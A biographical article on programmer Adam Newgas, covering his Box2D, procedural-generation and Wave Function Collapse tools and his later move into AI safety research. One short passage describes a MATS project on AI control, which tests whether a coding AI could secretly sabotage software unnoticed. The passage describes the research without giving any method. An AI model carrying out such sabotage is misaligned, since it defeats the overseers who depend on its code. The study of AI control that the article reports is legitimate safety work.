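# Adam Newgas (BorisTheBrave): from procedural generation to AI safety research

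## A financial software engineer who built game tools

Adam Newgas is a programmer and AI safety researcher who publishes online as BorisTheBrave. Newgas wrote financial software for 16 years, while also releasing tools for game developers and writing a blog about procedural generation, the use of algorithms to create game levels, images or other content instead of making it by hand. Newgas describes the site as a mix of game development and AI research, with some fiction and personal articles. Most public information about Newgas's career comes from that site, so the dates and motives are largely self-reported.

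In outline:

- From September 2008 Newgas wrote extensions for the Flash version of Box2D, a physics engine for games, and in January 2010 released an alpha of its version 2.1.
- In the early 2010s came plugins for the graphics programs GIMP and Blender.
- In 2019 Newgas began taking apart the level generators of published games, and put a first product, Tessera, on sale.
- Around the turn of 2025 Newgas left the finance job.
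- During 2025 Newgas studied AI safety independently, then joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers in that field with experienced mentors.

Most of the game tools work with tiles, which are small pictures or 3D blocks that a program lays side by side on a grid to make a larger map. A set of tiles is called a tileset. Tiles are hard to arrange because neighbours have to match. If a road runs off the right edge of one tile, the next tile needs a road on its left edge.

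Newgas's later research is about neural networks, which are programs made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training means running the network on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is close to the desired one. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, and reading its weights explains very little. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes internally. A level generator is easier to study because somebody wrote it, and its code, if available, contains the steps in order.

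### Physics for Flash games

Box2D computes how solid objects move, collide and come to rest in two dimensions. Erin Catto wrote it in C++. Many web games of the 2000s ran on Flash, a browser plug-in that used a different language, ActionScript 3. Flash developers therefore needed a port, a rewritten version that behaves like the original. Matt Bush released the first port in November 2007 and announced it in *Box2DFlashAS3 / News*. The credits of Box2DFlashAS3 2.0.1 list Catto, Bush and a third programmer, John Nesky.

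Newgas's "first proper contribution" came on 3 September 2008 with *b2ConcaveArc*. It added a third type of shape to the engine, a polygon with a circular arc cut out of one side, so that objects could have a smoothly hollowed edge. Two of these shapes could not collide with each other, and the engine calculated their masses incorrectly. Newgas later stopped maintaining the code and judged it "never that useful", but said it gave Nesky the idea for a more important feature, solid lines that objects can rest on.

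Newgas's addition the next day, *Box2D Raycasts* (2008), was more practical. A raycast finds what an imaginary line through the game world hits, so a game can use it to decide whether a guard sees the player or where a bullet lands. Box2D already had a function that tested a line against a shape. Newgas used the engine's sorted index of object positions to skip shapes the line could not touch, and wrote the feature for both Flash and C++.

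Buoyancy won a poll of features that readers wanted, and Newgas published it on 15 September in *b2BuoyancyController* (2008). The programmer specifies the surface of a fluid and a list of objects, and the controller calculates the lift and drag on each object at every time step. Newgas relied on Catto's notes for the geometry and admitted to having "fudged some of the drag calculations". He built the controller on a general class for anything that applies forces to objects, so that other effects could be added later. A tutorial by the Flash developer Emanuele Feronato (2013) uses the controller to float boxes dropped into a pool.

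The larger job was to bring the whole Flash port up to date with Catto's changes to the C++ version. The first revision that compiled ran three to four times slower than the old port, because Newgas had replaced earlier optimisations with plainer code. A later post, *Box2DAS3 back up to date*, reports that ten minutes spent reducing the engine's needless creation of new objects cut a benchmark from 1,537 to 1,378 milliseconds. When Catto announced a delay to Box2D 2.1 to add features, Newgas stopped waiting and released the Flash alpha on 15 January 2010. *Release of Box2DFlash 2.1a* (2010) announced it with a warning about bugs. Tuts+'s *Introduction to Box2D for Flash and AS3* tells beginners to download exactly that version. An independent GitHub wiki page from 2014 lists "BorisTheBrave" as the author of the native ActionScript port of Box2D 2.1 and as the contributor of controllers and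 buoyancy.

### Plugins and a parser

After Flash, Newgas's projects became smaller and more scattered. Sometime after the Box2D alpha, Newgas released Resynth Tileset, a plugin for the image editor GIMP that builds large tilesets with little drawing. The plugin led to a first article on tilesets and autotiling, where the user paints the terrain and the computer picks the tiles. Newgas kept returning to the subject for a decade.

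Newgas's Celtic Knots plugin for the 3D program Blender weaves curves around a framework mesh in the style of Celtic ornament. He tested it with Blender 2.68a, which dates it to about 2013. Another Blender plugin, Blue Noise Particles, scatters points at random but keeps them from falling very close together, which looks more natural than plain random scatter. Between the two, he wrote Axaxaxas, a Python 3.3 library that works out the grammatical structure of text. It uses Earley's method, which can handle any context-free grammar (roughly, one whose rules for forming a phrase don't depend on the surrounding text), including ambiguous ones. He salvaged the library from a more ambitious project that fell through.

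That seems to have been typical. In a post on learning to finish things, Newgas described years of hobby programming, trying something out and moving on, with "almost nothing tangible to show from that era".

### Tutorials

The blog became better known for its tutorials, which explain specialist algorithms to game programmers from the beginning. An early series, which the blog's list places before the summer of 2019, covers marching cubes and dual contouring, two ways of turning a formula or a grid of values into a surface. Games use these methods to let players dig into terrain without leaving the square-edged holes seen in *Minecraft*.

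Marching cubes is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where it lays a grid over the plane and marks each grid point as solid or empty. Each cell has four corners, each in one of two states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns. The program stores a piece of boundary line for each pattern and draws the matching piece in each cell, producing a closed outline. In three dimensions a cell has eight corners, so there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns, many of them rotations of one another. Marching cubes puts the points of its outline only on the edges of cells, so it cuts off any sharp corner that lies inside one. Dual contouring instead places a point inside each cell that the boundary crosses and connects the points of neighbouring cells. That point can sit exactly on a sharp corner, so the corner is preserved.

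The first method is ambiguous when two diagonally opposite corners are solid and the other two are empty, because the line can either join the solid corners or separate them. Newgas later wrote a separate article about this ambiguity, and also found it in the code for *Diablo*'s caves.

### Taking apart other people's games

The blog's other main genre has its own category, *Level Generation*, for articles that "break down how other games do their level generation". The first, *Dungeon Generation in Diablo 1* (2019), appeared on 14 July 2019. Fans had rebuilt readable source code for the 1996 game with the help of debugging files its makers had left behind. One person did most of that work, according to Kotaku's *Coder Spends 1,200 Hours Piecing Together Diablo's Source Code*. Newgas spent a week reading the rebuilt code. Each level fills a grid of 40 by 40 tiles, which the program builds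 in two passes. The first pass sets only where the player can walk and where the doors go, and the second chooses the tiles. The game mostly uses marching squares, the two-dimensional method described above, for the walls. The cave tileset has no tile for the awkward diagonal pattern, so the program finds that pattern beforehand and opens up one of its solid squares.

The material Newgas could read varied from game to game. For *Enter the Gungeon*, two weeks later, he read the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like source code. *Level Generation in SLIGE* (2020) drew on the surviving C code of an early random level maker for *Doom*. *Graph Rewriting for Procedural Level Generation* (2021) covered *Unexplored*, a 2017 game by Joris Dormans. Its generation rules are mostly written in a special-purpose language, and the developers helped him. *Unexplored*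 starts from a diagram of places and connections and repeatedly replaces a small part of it with a more elaborate one. Newgas (2021) wrote in *Dungeon Generation in Unexplored* that the resulting levels resemble *Zelda* dungeons, where the player must find keys and solve puzzles to progress.

The clearest example is *Dungeon Generation in Binding of Isaac* (2020). Many tutorials already claimed to show how to generate floors like that game's, but Newgas found that most got the algorithm wrong. Newgas, who had once written an ActionScript decompiler, based the article on decompiled Flash code and on answers from Florian Himsl, who programmed the original game, and Simon Parzer, a key developer of the remake.

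Newgas first divides the program's work into three steps: decide which cells of the map hold rooms, give some of those rooms a special purpose, and fill in the interiors. The map is nine cells wide and eight high. Each cell has a two-digit number, with the row in the tens and the column in the units, so adding 10 moves down one row and adding 1 moves right one column. The number of rooms is 5, plus 2.6 times the level number, plus a random 0 or 1, which gives 7 or 8 rooms on the first level and two or three more on each level after it.

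The program puts a starting room in cell 35 and adds it to a queue. It then takes rooms from the queue one by one and considers the four cells around each. It gives up on a cell if

- the cell already holds a room,
- more than one of the cell's own neighbours holds a room,
- the level has enough rooms, or
- a coin flip goes against it.

Otherwise the cell becomes a room and joins the queue.

The second test keeps *Isaac*'s branching corridors from forming loops. For example, the starting room, 35, might produce rooms in 45 below it and 36 to its right. When the program reaches 45, it considers adding a room in 46. That cell already touches two rooms, 45 and 36, so the program leaves it empty and the four cells don't form a ring. The test also prevents longer rings, because the cell that would complete one must touch at least two rooms.

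The same procedure determines where the special rooms go. The program keeps a list of dead ends, which are rooms that failed to produce any neighbour. Because the map grows outwards, the last dead end on the list is among the rooms furthest from the start, so the program puts the boss there. If the boss room is next to the start, or the map has the wrong number of rooms, the program discards the map and begins again. It places most other special rooms in random dead ends. For the secret room, it looks for an empty cell that touches at least three rooms, and relaxes its requirements after 300 failed attempts and again after 600, so the room usually ends up near a junction. The designers made every room accessible from all four sides, so the interiors don't need to be fitted to the map.

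Newgas then describes how the same code was adapted for the remake, *Rebirth*, which adds L-shaped rooms and others that span several cells. Parzer kept Himsl's test but applied it only to the cell beside the door. The rest of a large room only needs empty space, so loops can now appear, often as two big rooms side by side with two doors between them. The article includes a simplified JavaScript generator that readers can run and change.

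Some of these reconstructions are more reliable than others. The one for *Isaac* is among the most reliable, since Himsl also published a video describing the algorithm. For *Diablo*, Newgas worked from the fans' approximation of the code, skipped many of the small repair routines, and in one place admitted to not knowing why the programmers had done things as they did. *Dungeon Generation in Enter The Gungeon* (2019) explains that the game's levels start from hand-made diagrams, between four and eight per stage. The program inserts extra rooms into a diagram before positioning anything, then cuts the diagram into loops and loop-free branches, lays out each piece separately, and fits the pieces together. After publication, a commenter writing as one of the developers called the article "spot on in our intentions".

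Newgas noticed that *Diablo*, *Gungeon* and *Isaac* all generate an abstract plan first and make it concrete later. This makes the inserted rooms in *Gungeon* possible, because a room is much easier to add to a diagram than to a finished map of tiles.

Game developers read these pieces. The trade site 80 Level summarised one in *Studying Dungeon Generation in Enter The Gungeon*. When Ktotoetoia asked *How can i make map generation like in "the binding of Isaac"* in a 2021 thread on the Godot game engine's forum, a reply recommended the *Isaac* article.

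### Day job, hobby, sideline

None of this was Newgas's job. In *Becoming Cracked*, posted on 10 February 2025, Newgas wrote about recently quitting "after 16 years as a Financial Software Engineer", without naming an employer. That career would have begun in 2008 or 2009, close to the first Box2D posts, so Newgas wrote nearly all of the game software in the evenings, at weekends and at the occasional game jam, an event where people build a small game in a few days.

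The hobby did start to bring in money. Newgas (2019) announced a "first ever commercial release", the level-building add-on Tessera. Newgas was also invited to speak, and Set Side B featured one sixteen-minute talk in *Roguelike Celebration*. In an introduction to procedural generation, Newgas still used the word hobbyist, but now sold Tessera, a tool built on a "niche algorithm" called Wave Function Collapse, and had recently taught a "masterclass" at Everything Procedural. Breda University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands has hosted this yearly conference since 2016 for students and professionals from large and small studios, according to 80 Level's *Join Industry Leaders At EPC2025*. The introduction is undated, but the blog lists it between an entry for a 2023 game jam and the post about quitting, so the class probably took place in 2023 or 2024.

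## Wave Function Collapse, DeBroglie and Tessera

Wave Function Collapse (WFC), the "niche algorithm" behind Tessera, fills a grid with tiles so that every tile fits its neighbours. Each cell starts with many possible tiles and ends with one, and the name is only an analogy between this process and quantum mechanics. Maxim Gumin, an independent game developer, published it in 2016. Newgas built a free library and a commercial product around WFC, and wrote a series of tutorials about it.

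### From solving puzzles to making levels

Newgas's main tutorial, *A simple guide to constraint solving* (2020), starts with a 4 by 4 sudoku, in which each row, column and corner box must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once each. A program can write all four numbers into every empty square, then cross out the ones the rules forbid. If a row already has a 4, no other square in that row can be a 4. One crossing-out often leads to another, and in an easy puzzle this leaves a single number in every square. In a harder puzzle the program gets stuck, so it guesses a number and carries on. If some square then has no numbers left, the guess was wrong, and the program goes back and crosses out the number it guessed.

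Constraint solving means finding values for many variables at once by repeatedly removing the options that break a rule. A sudoku has one solution, but a set of tiles usually has thousands of valid arrangements. If the program makes its guesses at random, it produces a different valid map on each run. The basic version of WFC works like this:

1. Give every cell a list of all the tiles.
2. Among the cells with more than one tile left, pick the least uncertain.
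3. Choose one of its tiles at random and delete the others.
4. Delete every tile elsewhere that no longer fits, and keep going until nothing changes.
5. Return to step 2, unless every cell is down to one tile.

For example, a row of three cells might be filled using three kinds of tile: sea, coast and land. Sea and land may not touch, but any other pair may, including two of the same. Of the 27 ways to fill the row, 17 obey this rule. If a designer makes the left cell sea, the middle cell can only be sea or coast. The right cell can still be any of the three, because each can go next to coast. If the designer then makes the right cell land, the middle cell can no longer be sea. Only coast is left, so the program places it without guessing.

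Without the designer, WFC would have filled the cells in a different order. Once the first cell was sea, the middle cell had two options and the last had three, so WFC would have filled the middle cell next. Newgas reasons that a cell with few options is probably next to filled cells and is likely to cause trouble if the program leaves it until later. Starting in several places at once can produce regions that no tile can join.

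Counting options works if all tiles are equally likely. If the designer makes some tiles rarer than others, WFC measures a cell's uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of tile i among those still possible in the cell. A cell with two equally likely tiles has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. A cell with three tiles at probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of only 0.39, so WFC fills it first even though it has more options.

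### Arc consistency

The deletions in step 4 follow a rule called arc consistency. An arc is a constraint between two variables, here two neighbouring cells. For a tile to remain possible in a cell, each neighbouring cell must still have at least one possible tile that can stand beside it, known as a support. If a tile has no support on one of its sides, the program deletes it. That may remove the last support for a tile in the next cell, so a single choice can cause deletions far across the grid.

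Gumin's first version used AC-3, a solver that dates from 1977. AC-3 keeps a list of pairs of neighbouring cells to check. For each pair, it searches one cell for a tile compatible with each tile in the other, and deletes the tiles that have no match. Whenever a cell loses a tile, AC-3 puts the pairs that link it to its other neighbours back on the list. It doesn't record which tile the cell lost, so it has to repeat the whole search for each of those pairs.

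AC-4, which Roger Mohr and Thomas Henderson published in 1986, counts the supports once at the start and then only subtracts from those counts. In the row of three, the middle cell begins with two supports on its left for sea (sea and coast), three for coast (all three tiles), and two for land (coast and land). Fixing the left cell as sea removes coast and land from that cell. The counts fall to one for sea, one for coast and zero for land, so AC-4 removes land from the middle cell. Later, fixing the right cell as land reduces sea's count on that side to zero, and AC-4 removes sea from the middle cell too.

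Both algorithms end up deleting the same tiles. AC-4 is usually faster on tile maps, and Newgas uses it, but it starts slowly and needs a lot of memory because it keeps one count for every tile on every side of every cell. A 3 by 3 grid with four tiles needs 144 counts. When the program takes back a guess, it also has to restore the old counts.

Arc consistency checks only two cells at a time. In a single row, that is enough to guarantee that a valid arrangement still exists. In a two-dimensional grid, every pair of cells can pass the check even when no arrangement of the whole grid works. The problem shows up only when some cell has no possible tiles left, which is called a contradiction. Gumin found that contradictions are rare with a sensible tileset, so the original WFC just starts again from an empty grid when one occurs.

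### Model Synthesis, the earlier version

Most of this was not new in 2016. Paul Merrell's page *Model Synthesis* dates his algorithm of that name to 2007 and his dissertation on it, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, to 2009. Merrell describes WFC as a nearly identical reimplementation of his algorithm. Newgas, who had no stake in the matter, came to much the same conclusion in *Model Synthesis and Modifying in Blocks*, which credits Merrell with most of the key ideas, above all the insight that random choices turn any constraint solver into a generator. In *WaveFunctionCollapse*, however, Karth and Smith (2021) present WFC as a new family of algorithms that Gumin invented.

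Gumin's first addition was to choose the cell with the lowest entropy at each step, whereas Model Synthesis fills cells in a fixed order. His second was an "overlapping" mode, which learns from small patches of a sample picture, such as every 3 by 3 block, instead of from pairs of neighbours. Newgas calls the additions nice but not essential, and suspects that Model Synthesis failed to catch on for more mundane reasons. It came with 3D tiles, which are hard to design, and C++ code, which is hard to get running. Its website was also down for several years. Gumin's version had simple pictures, animations and a catchier name.

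Merrell (2021) compared Model Synthesis with WFC and found that the order of choosing cells hardly matters for small outputs, but that choosing the lowest-entropy cell makes failure much more likely for some large ones. On certain inputs, Model Synthesis finished in seconds, while WFC had not finished after 20 minutes. Newgas found that one of Merrell's samples, a deliberately awkward 3D tileset called Escheresque, also worked better with certain fixed orders.

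Newgas also used Escheresque to compare ways of handling contradictions on an area of 30 by 30 by 10 cells. Starting again was hopeless, because contradictions are more likely in larger areas. Backtracking, where the program undoes its latest guess and tries another, got further but eventually got stuck trying variations in a region that had no solution.

Merrell's own method, modifying in blocks, did fill the whole area. It starts from a simple arrangement known to be valid, such as flat ground with air above, and regenerates one small block at a time. The tiles around the edge of each block stay fixed while the program regenerates the inside, so the new tiles must join up with the old. If a block fails, the program retries only that block, and if it keeps failing, the program can keep the old tiles. The blocks overlap, so later ones overwrite the edges of earlier ones. Newgas found that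 the method needed careful tuning, and decided not to add it to Tessera unless users specifically asked for it.

### Why local rules aren't enough

A map can satisfy every rule about neighbouring tiles and still be useless as a level. Tessera's *Path Constraints Tutorial* gives the example of a map of grass and path tiles where the player can walk only on the paths. The rules prevent a path from ending at the edge of a tile, but they don't ensure that all the paths connect, so the map may contain separate networks with no route between them. Detecting this requires checking the whole map, and WFC compares only nearby cells.

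Large maps also look monotonous, because the same rules and tile frequencies apply everywhere. That suits the textures WFC was designed to make, but Newgas wrote in *Wave Function Collapse tips and tricks* (2020) that it makes practical game levels hard to produce.

Newgas's first answer was DeBroglie, an open-source C# library named after a quantum physicist. He announced it in *DeBroglie v0.1* (6 October 2018). Besides backtracking, it offers non-local constraints, which are rules about the whole output. Its documentation lists rules that make the map symmetrical, set a minimum or maximum number of a given tile, or keep certain tiles apart.

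The path constraints are the most important, and Newgas described them as "my novel contribution to WFC". The designer marks some tiles as path tiles. DeBroglie's *Path Constraints* documents three versions. The first requires a route between all the path tiles, the second requires at least two independent routes, and the third forbids loops, so a designer can get layouts like those of *The Binding of Isaac*.

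DeBroglie checks whether paths can connect while the map is still incomplete, whereas a naive version would generate a whole map and throw it away if they didn't. It treats every cell that could still hold a path tile as a point in a network, linked to the neighbouring points, and searches that network with a modified version of a 1972 algorithm by Robert Tarjan. Suppose two stretches of path lie on either side of a lake, and only one cell between them can still become path. Every possible route goes through that cell, so the constraint deletes all its other options. Ordinary propagation then removes any options in the surrounding cells that no longer fit.

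Other researchers had already generated connected levels with answer set programming, a general method for solving problems stated as logical rules, and one group had published a similar approach to connectivity in 2015. Newgas's claim to novelty is that nobody had applied such constraints to WFC. Newgas also claims, without giving timings, that the method performs much better than answer set programming because a dedicated graph algorithm replaces many small logical rules.

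A connected map can still be monotonous or untidy. The constraint requires a route but not a simple one, so rivers and roads tend to have pointless junctions. Newgas suggests leaving junction tiles out of the set or making them very rare. To reduce monotony, the tips article recommends the method of *Caves of Qud*, whose developers divide the map into areas and run WFC on each with different tiles.

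A later post, *Driven WaveFunctionCollapse* (2021), goes further and leaves the level's overall structure to another method, with WFC filling in only the details. *Diablo* and *Enter the Gungeon* also settle the structure before the details.

### Tessera

DeBroglie is flexible but awkward to configure, because users have to write code or edit configuration files, and level designers often prefer to do neither. Tessera puts the same solver inside the Unity game engine, with a visual interface. Newgas announced it on 28 November 2019 in *Tessera 3d tile level generation* (2019), admitted to spending far more time on the interface and examples than on the algorithm, and didn't expect it to sell well. Ten weeks later there was enough demand for a more expensive edition with the source code and extra features, which Newgas announced in *Tessera Pro Released* (2020). Only that edition includes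 the path constraints.

In August 2021 Newgas presented a paper on the software at a workshop on procedural content generation, part of the Foundations of Digital Games (FDG) conference. In the accompanying blog post, *Tessera* (2021), he promised an account of how the tool makes WFC "somewhat less daunting". The paper, *Tessera* (Newgas, 2021), starts from four weaknesses of plain WFC: its rules are only local, its sample-based input becomes inconvenient, its output is hard to control, and AC-3 is a weak solver.

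When the program works from a sample, it allows only the tile combinations that appear in the sample. The designer therefore has to draw a small map that includes every pair of tiles that may touch, in every rotation. This is easy with five tiles but impractical with a hundred. In Tessera, the designer paints the tiles instead. Each face of a cube-shaped tile has a 3 by 3 grid of squares, which the designer colours, for example brown where a path leaves the tile and green where there is grass. Two tiles may touch if each square on one facing side matches the colour of the square opposite it.

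The designer can therefore finish each tile without thinking about the others. Nine squares also carry more information than one label for the whole face. The pattern turns with the tile, so the program can work out which rotated tiles fit together. This matters mostly in 3D, where two cube faces can meet in eight ways. The path constraints use the same paint, with the colour of the central square showing where a path continues. The main limitation is that painting doesn't work with WFC's overlapping mode.

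Tessera also has "big tiles", such as a house that covers several cells. The program cuts the house into single-cell tiles and adds rules that keep them in their original arrangement. *Bad North*, a strategy game with small generated islands, had already used large pieces in this way for its curving beaches.

Tessera treats any tiles already in the scene as fixed, so a designer can place the entrance and a landmark by hand and let the software fill in the rest. It can also work in several passes. In one of the paper's examples, the first pass lays out streets and the second fills the gaps with skyscrapers on a finer grid. If generation fails, Tessera can report where the contradiction arose and which tiles caused it, and the designer can often tell from this what tile is missing. Even so, Newgas concluded that the output remained hard to control.

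### Endless and editable levels

Games like *Minecraft* create their worlds piece by piece as the player explores. WFC is badly suited to this because a choice in one cell can affect cells any distance away. The usual solution is to generate one chunk at a time near the player and make each new chunk fit its neighbours. The world then depends on the player's route as well as the random seed, the number that is supposed to determine all of it. With the same seed, someone who walks north and then east will see different terrain from someone who walks east and then north.

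Newgas's solution, in *Infinite Modifying in Blocks* (2021), adapts Merrell's blocks. A block depends only on the earlier blocks it overlaps, not on everything that came before it. Newgas therefore looked for a pattern of blocks in which every chain of dependencies comes to an end, and settled on four layers:

- Layer 1 is an endless square grid of blocks with small gaps between them. None of them touch, so the program can generate them in any order.
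- Layer 2 repeats the grid half a block to the side. Each of its blocks overlaps two from layer 1, replaces some of their tiles and has to fit the rest.
- Layer 3 moves half a block along the other axis and does the same to layer 2.
- Layer 4 moves half a block sideways again, and its blocks are the finished map.

Each finished block always depends on 12 earlier blocks: two in layer 3, four in layer 2 and six in layer 1. The four blocks in layer 2 need only six in layer 1, rather than eight, because side-by-side blocks share one. The program can generate any part of the world on demand, and the same seed gives the same result whichever way the player walks. By layer 4 the program has replaced every tile at least once, which hides the joins.

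The method takes at least four times as much computation as ordinary chunks, though storing the earlier layers avoids repeating it. It is most reliable if the map starts filled with a simple valid pattern, because a block that fails can then keep its existing tiles. It can't enforce any constraint larger than a block, such as a path constraint over the whole world, so designers who want endless levels have to give up that guarantee, which DeBroglie offers for finite ones.

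*Editable WFC* (2022) describes a form of autotiling that lets users change a generated level. When a user changes one tile, the program regenerates the whole level using the old level as a guide, altering other tiles where the rules require it.

WFC uses only information about which cells are neighbours, so the cells don't have to be square. Tessera can place tiles on triangular and hexagonal grids or around a sphere. The geometry of such grids is fiddly, so Newgas collected lessons from several projects into a C# library, Sylves, released on 22 February 2023 (*Announcing Sylves*, 2023). According to Sylves' *Introduction*, all its grids share one interface, so a programmer can write an algorithm once and run it on squares, hexagons or an irregular mesh. The library also finds routes across grids and supports ray casting, which Newgas had added to Box2D in 2008.

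### Who uses the software

Newgas has only a partial idea of who uses his tools. In *Projects Using My Software* (2023), he writes that plenty of people seem to use them but few get in touch. The page names four outside projects made with Tessera, including *Escape From Darkerlands*, a mobile game, and *Project Electric Sheep*, a walking simulator that uses it for buildings. It also lists one project for DeBroglie, a map generator for the role-playing game *Wrath & Glory*, and one for Sylves, a ten-minute puzzle game called *With The Grain*. The best-known games in the field, *Bad North*, *Caves of Qud* and *Townscaper*, use their own versions of WFC.

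Ecosyste.ms' *debroglie*, a catalogue page for open-source software, lists 496 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks) for DeBroglie and 7,290 downloads from NuGet, the main package site for C#. The download count probably understates its use, because DeBroglie's *Introduction* tells Unity users to copy the files into their project by hand, and NuGet doesn't count those copies.

Tessera has done better, although it costs money and came out later. By 2021 it ranked 29th among level-design tools in the Unity Asset Store, and Newgas attributed its greater success mostly to ease of use. On its store pages, 337 users have marked the basic edition, *Tessera Procedural Tile Based Generator*, as a favourite, and 606 have marked *Tessera Pro*, which has 27 ratings. Neither page gives sales figures. At least two later academic works on tiles that span several cells discuss Tessera's big tiles. Newgas released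 version 6.4.1 of the basic edition on 2 March 2026, more than a year after leaving the finance job.

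## The move into AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Newgas was writing about AI two years before leaving the finance job, at first in relation to games. In a post from around the start of 2023, Newgas observed that game designers were reluctant to use language models, neural networks trained to continue a piece of text, because they couldn't control the output well enough. This was much the same complaint as with WFC. Later that year, the rules of ProcJam, an event for makers of procedural generation, excluded most forms of AI. Newgas tested the limits of this rule by having an AI design and build an ordinary generator that ran without AI, but got bored after a few days.

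By then Newgas was also studying AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In spring 2023 Newgas joined an interpretability hackathon, a short event where teams quickly build or test something, but had to leave halfway through and contributed little. Newgas mainly learned how bad the software tools were. To study a network, researchers read its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input, and often change some of them to see what happens. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, allows this through hooks, small functions attached to part of a network that run whenever data passes through it. On 4 May Newgas released a library that makes hooks and activations easier to work with, announced in *nice hooks* (2023).

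### Asking Llama about harm

At the next AI safety hackathon, over a weekend in late 2024, Newgas, Sinem Erisken and Pandelis Mouratoglou tested how Llama, a Meta language model, responds to moral dilemmas. Newgas reported on 2 December that their paper had won third place (*Utilitarian Decision-Making in Models*, 2024). The hackathon's host, Apart Research, supported further work, and a longer account, *Do No Harm?* (2025), appeared on 6 February.

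The team used two questionnaires about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall outcome. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements written for people, and the Greatest Good Benchmark is an expanded version for AI. Some statements concern instrumental harm, which means hurting someone for a greater good. Others concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help strangers as readily as friends. Llama rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The team averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking only the most likely rating. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 mostly scored between 2 and 3 on instrumental harm, where people tend to score around 4.

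The team then tried to change the answers by steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. They used a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that finds features in Llama (properties of the input that the network represents internally) and lets users turn them up or down. The team adjusted the ten features that responded most to the word "moral" by up to 0.5 in either direction, because larger changes produced nonsense. Llama 3.3's answers were much harder to shift than Llama 3.1's. A second test on Llama 3.3, using 59 features connected with words such as "integrity" and "dignity", shifted its answers about impartial beneficence more than its answers about harm. Goodfire's labels were a poor guide to the features' effects, since two features with labels similar to "fairness" could differ greatly in how much they changed the answers.

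Finally, the team inverted the statements. One original statement was that it is permissible to humiliate someone publicly if that stops them harming countless innocent people. The inverted version was that it is morally necessary to risk the harm rather than humiliate them. Anyone who rejects the first should accept the second. The team reversed the scoring to match, so a consistent model would score about the same on both versions. Llama 3.3's score instead went from low to high on most of the benchmark's questions about harm, and its answers became easier to steer.

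This result weakens another of the study's main findings, that "harmlessness runs deep" in Llama 3.3. A model that tends to disagree with harsh-sounding statements would look opposed to harm in the first version and in favour of it in the second, without holding either view. *Do No Harm?* acknowledges that Llama's apparent stance may reflect framing more than principle, and cautions that answers of a single token (a word or part of a word) may not capture the model's reasoning.

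### Leaving finance

Four days later, Newgas published *Becoming Cracked* (slang for becoming extremely skilled), the post about quitting. Newgas called the plan "a bit of a lateral career shift" and wrote that it had caused a fair amount of soul-searching, because learning new things is hard.

Newgas described the months that followed as a sabbatical, although there was no job to go back to, and spent them learning AI safety, partly through independent research projects. These included the study of how small networks compute ANDs and several smaller interpretability experiments. Newgas also kept writing tutorials. Newgas liked the existing ones for TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability, but found them wordy and wrote a one-page reference. At a short hackathon sponsored by Campaign Lab, Newgas and Ben Dunn Flores built a prototype unrelated to safety, which summarises community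 organisers' chat logs.

Newgas did most of the research alone, though not entirely by choice. When a reader offered to help on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, Newgas admitted having "struggled for collaborators". Attempts to join other people's projects had always failed because of scheduling conflicts. Years of blogging about dungeon generators hadn't brought the right contacts either, and Newgas's server on the chat service Discord was "full of game dev and procedural art enthusiasts, not AI safety experts". Newgas also said the projects had begun purely as a way to learn, with little thought of serious output. By the time of this exchange, Newgas had joined MATS and was working more with others.

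### MATS and AI control

The summer 2025 programme ran for ten weeks from June to August, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS. Fellows work full time, and applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety.

Newgas's MATS project was in AI control rather than interpretability. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are secretly trying to cause harm. Newgas worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a more realistic setting for testing whether an AI that writes software could sabotage it unnoticed. MATS (2025) names Buck Shlegeris as the mentor in its list of the summer's projects.

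All the fellows took part in a poster session on 22 August. The two-sentence summary of Newgas's poster seems to be the main public record of the project. Newgas wasn't ready to write about it that autumn, explaining that Redwood has a high bar for publication.

### A house quiz and a graphics card

Newgas published some side projects during and just after MATS. The most popular began as a plan to give AI models the Myers-Briggs personality test, continuing the hackathon's approach of using tests written for people. The Myers-Briggs scoring rules were not free, so Newgas used an online quiz that sorts people into the four school houses of the *Harry Potter* books. The result, *Claude is a Ravenclaw*, appeared on 4 July 2025. It became Newgas's top post on LessWrong, which Newgas found mildly annoying.

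Newgas gave the quiz to 17 models, asked each question 20 times, and used the answers to simulate how often each house would get the highest score. The table shows each house's chance of winning, not its share of the answers. Ravenclaw, the house for clever pupils, was the most likely winner for 14 models, with a 100% chance for six. Hufflepuff, known for loyalty, was the most likely winner for the other three: Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Slytherin, the house of the books' main villain, never had more than a 5% chance.

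Newgas wrote that Claude 3 Opus was the only model to favour Gryffindor, but the table puts Ravenclaw ahead, by 50.6% to 48.7%. At a reader's suggestion, Newgas later tested a small Qwen model before and after other researchers had trained it on bad medical advice. The training raised the model's chance of Slytherin from zero to 1.7%. Newgas's comment gives the original Qwen model a 71% chance of Ravenclaw, but the updated table in the LessWrong version gives it 51.1%. If the figures can move by about 20 points between runs, another run could easily have put Claude 3 Opus in Gryffindor.

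The other project to get a full write-up was an exercise in programming graphics cards, the chips that train and run most neural networks. *Accelerated Game Of Life with CUDA / Triton*, posted on 11 September 2025, uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Newgas timed one step on a grid of 65,536 by 65,536 cells:

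| Version | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 223 ms |
| PyTorch with its operations automatically combined | 38.1 ms |
| Simple program in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its cards | 26 ms |
| CUDA, with each thread handling four cells | 14.7 ms |
| CUDA, with each cell stored as one bit | 1.84 ms |

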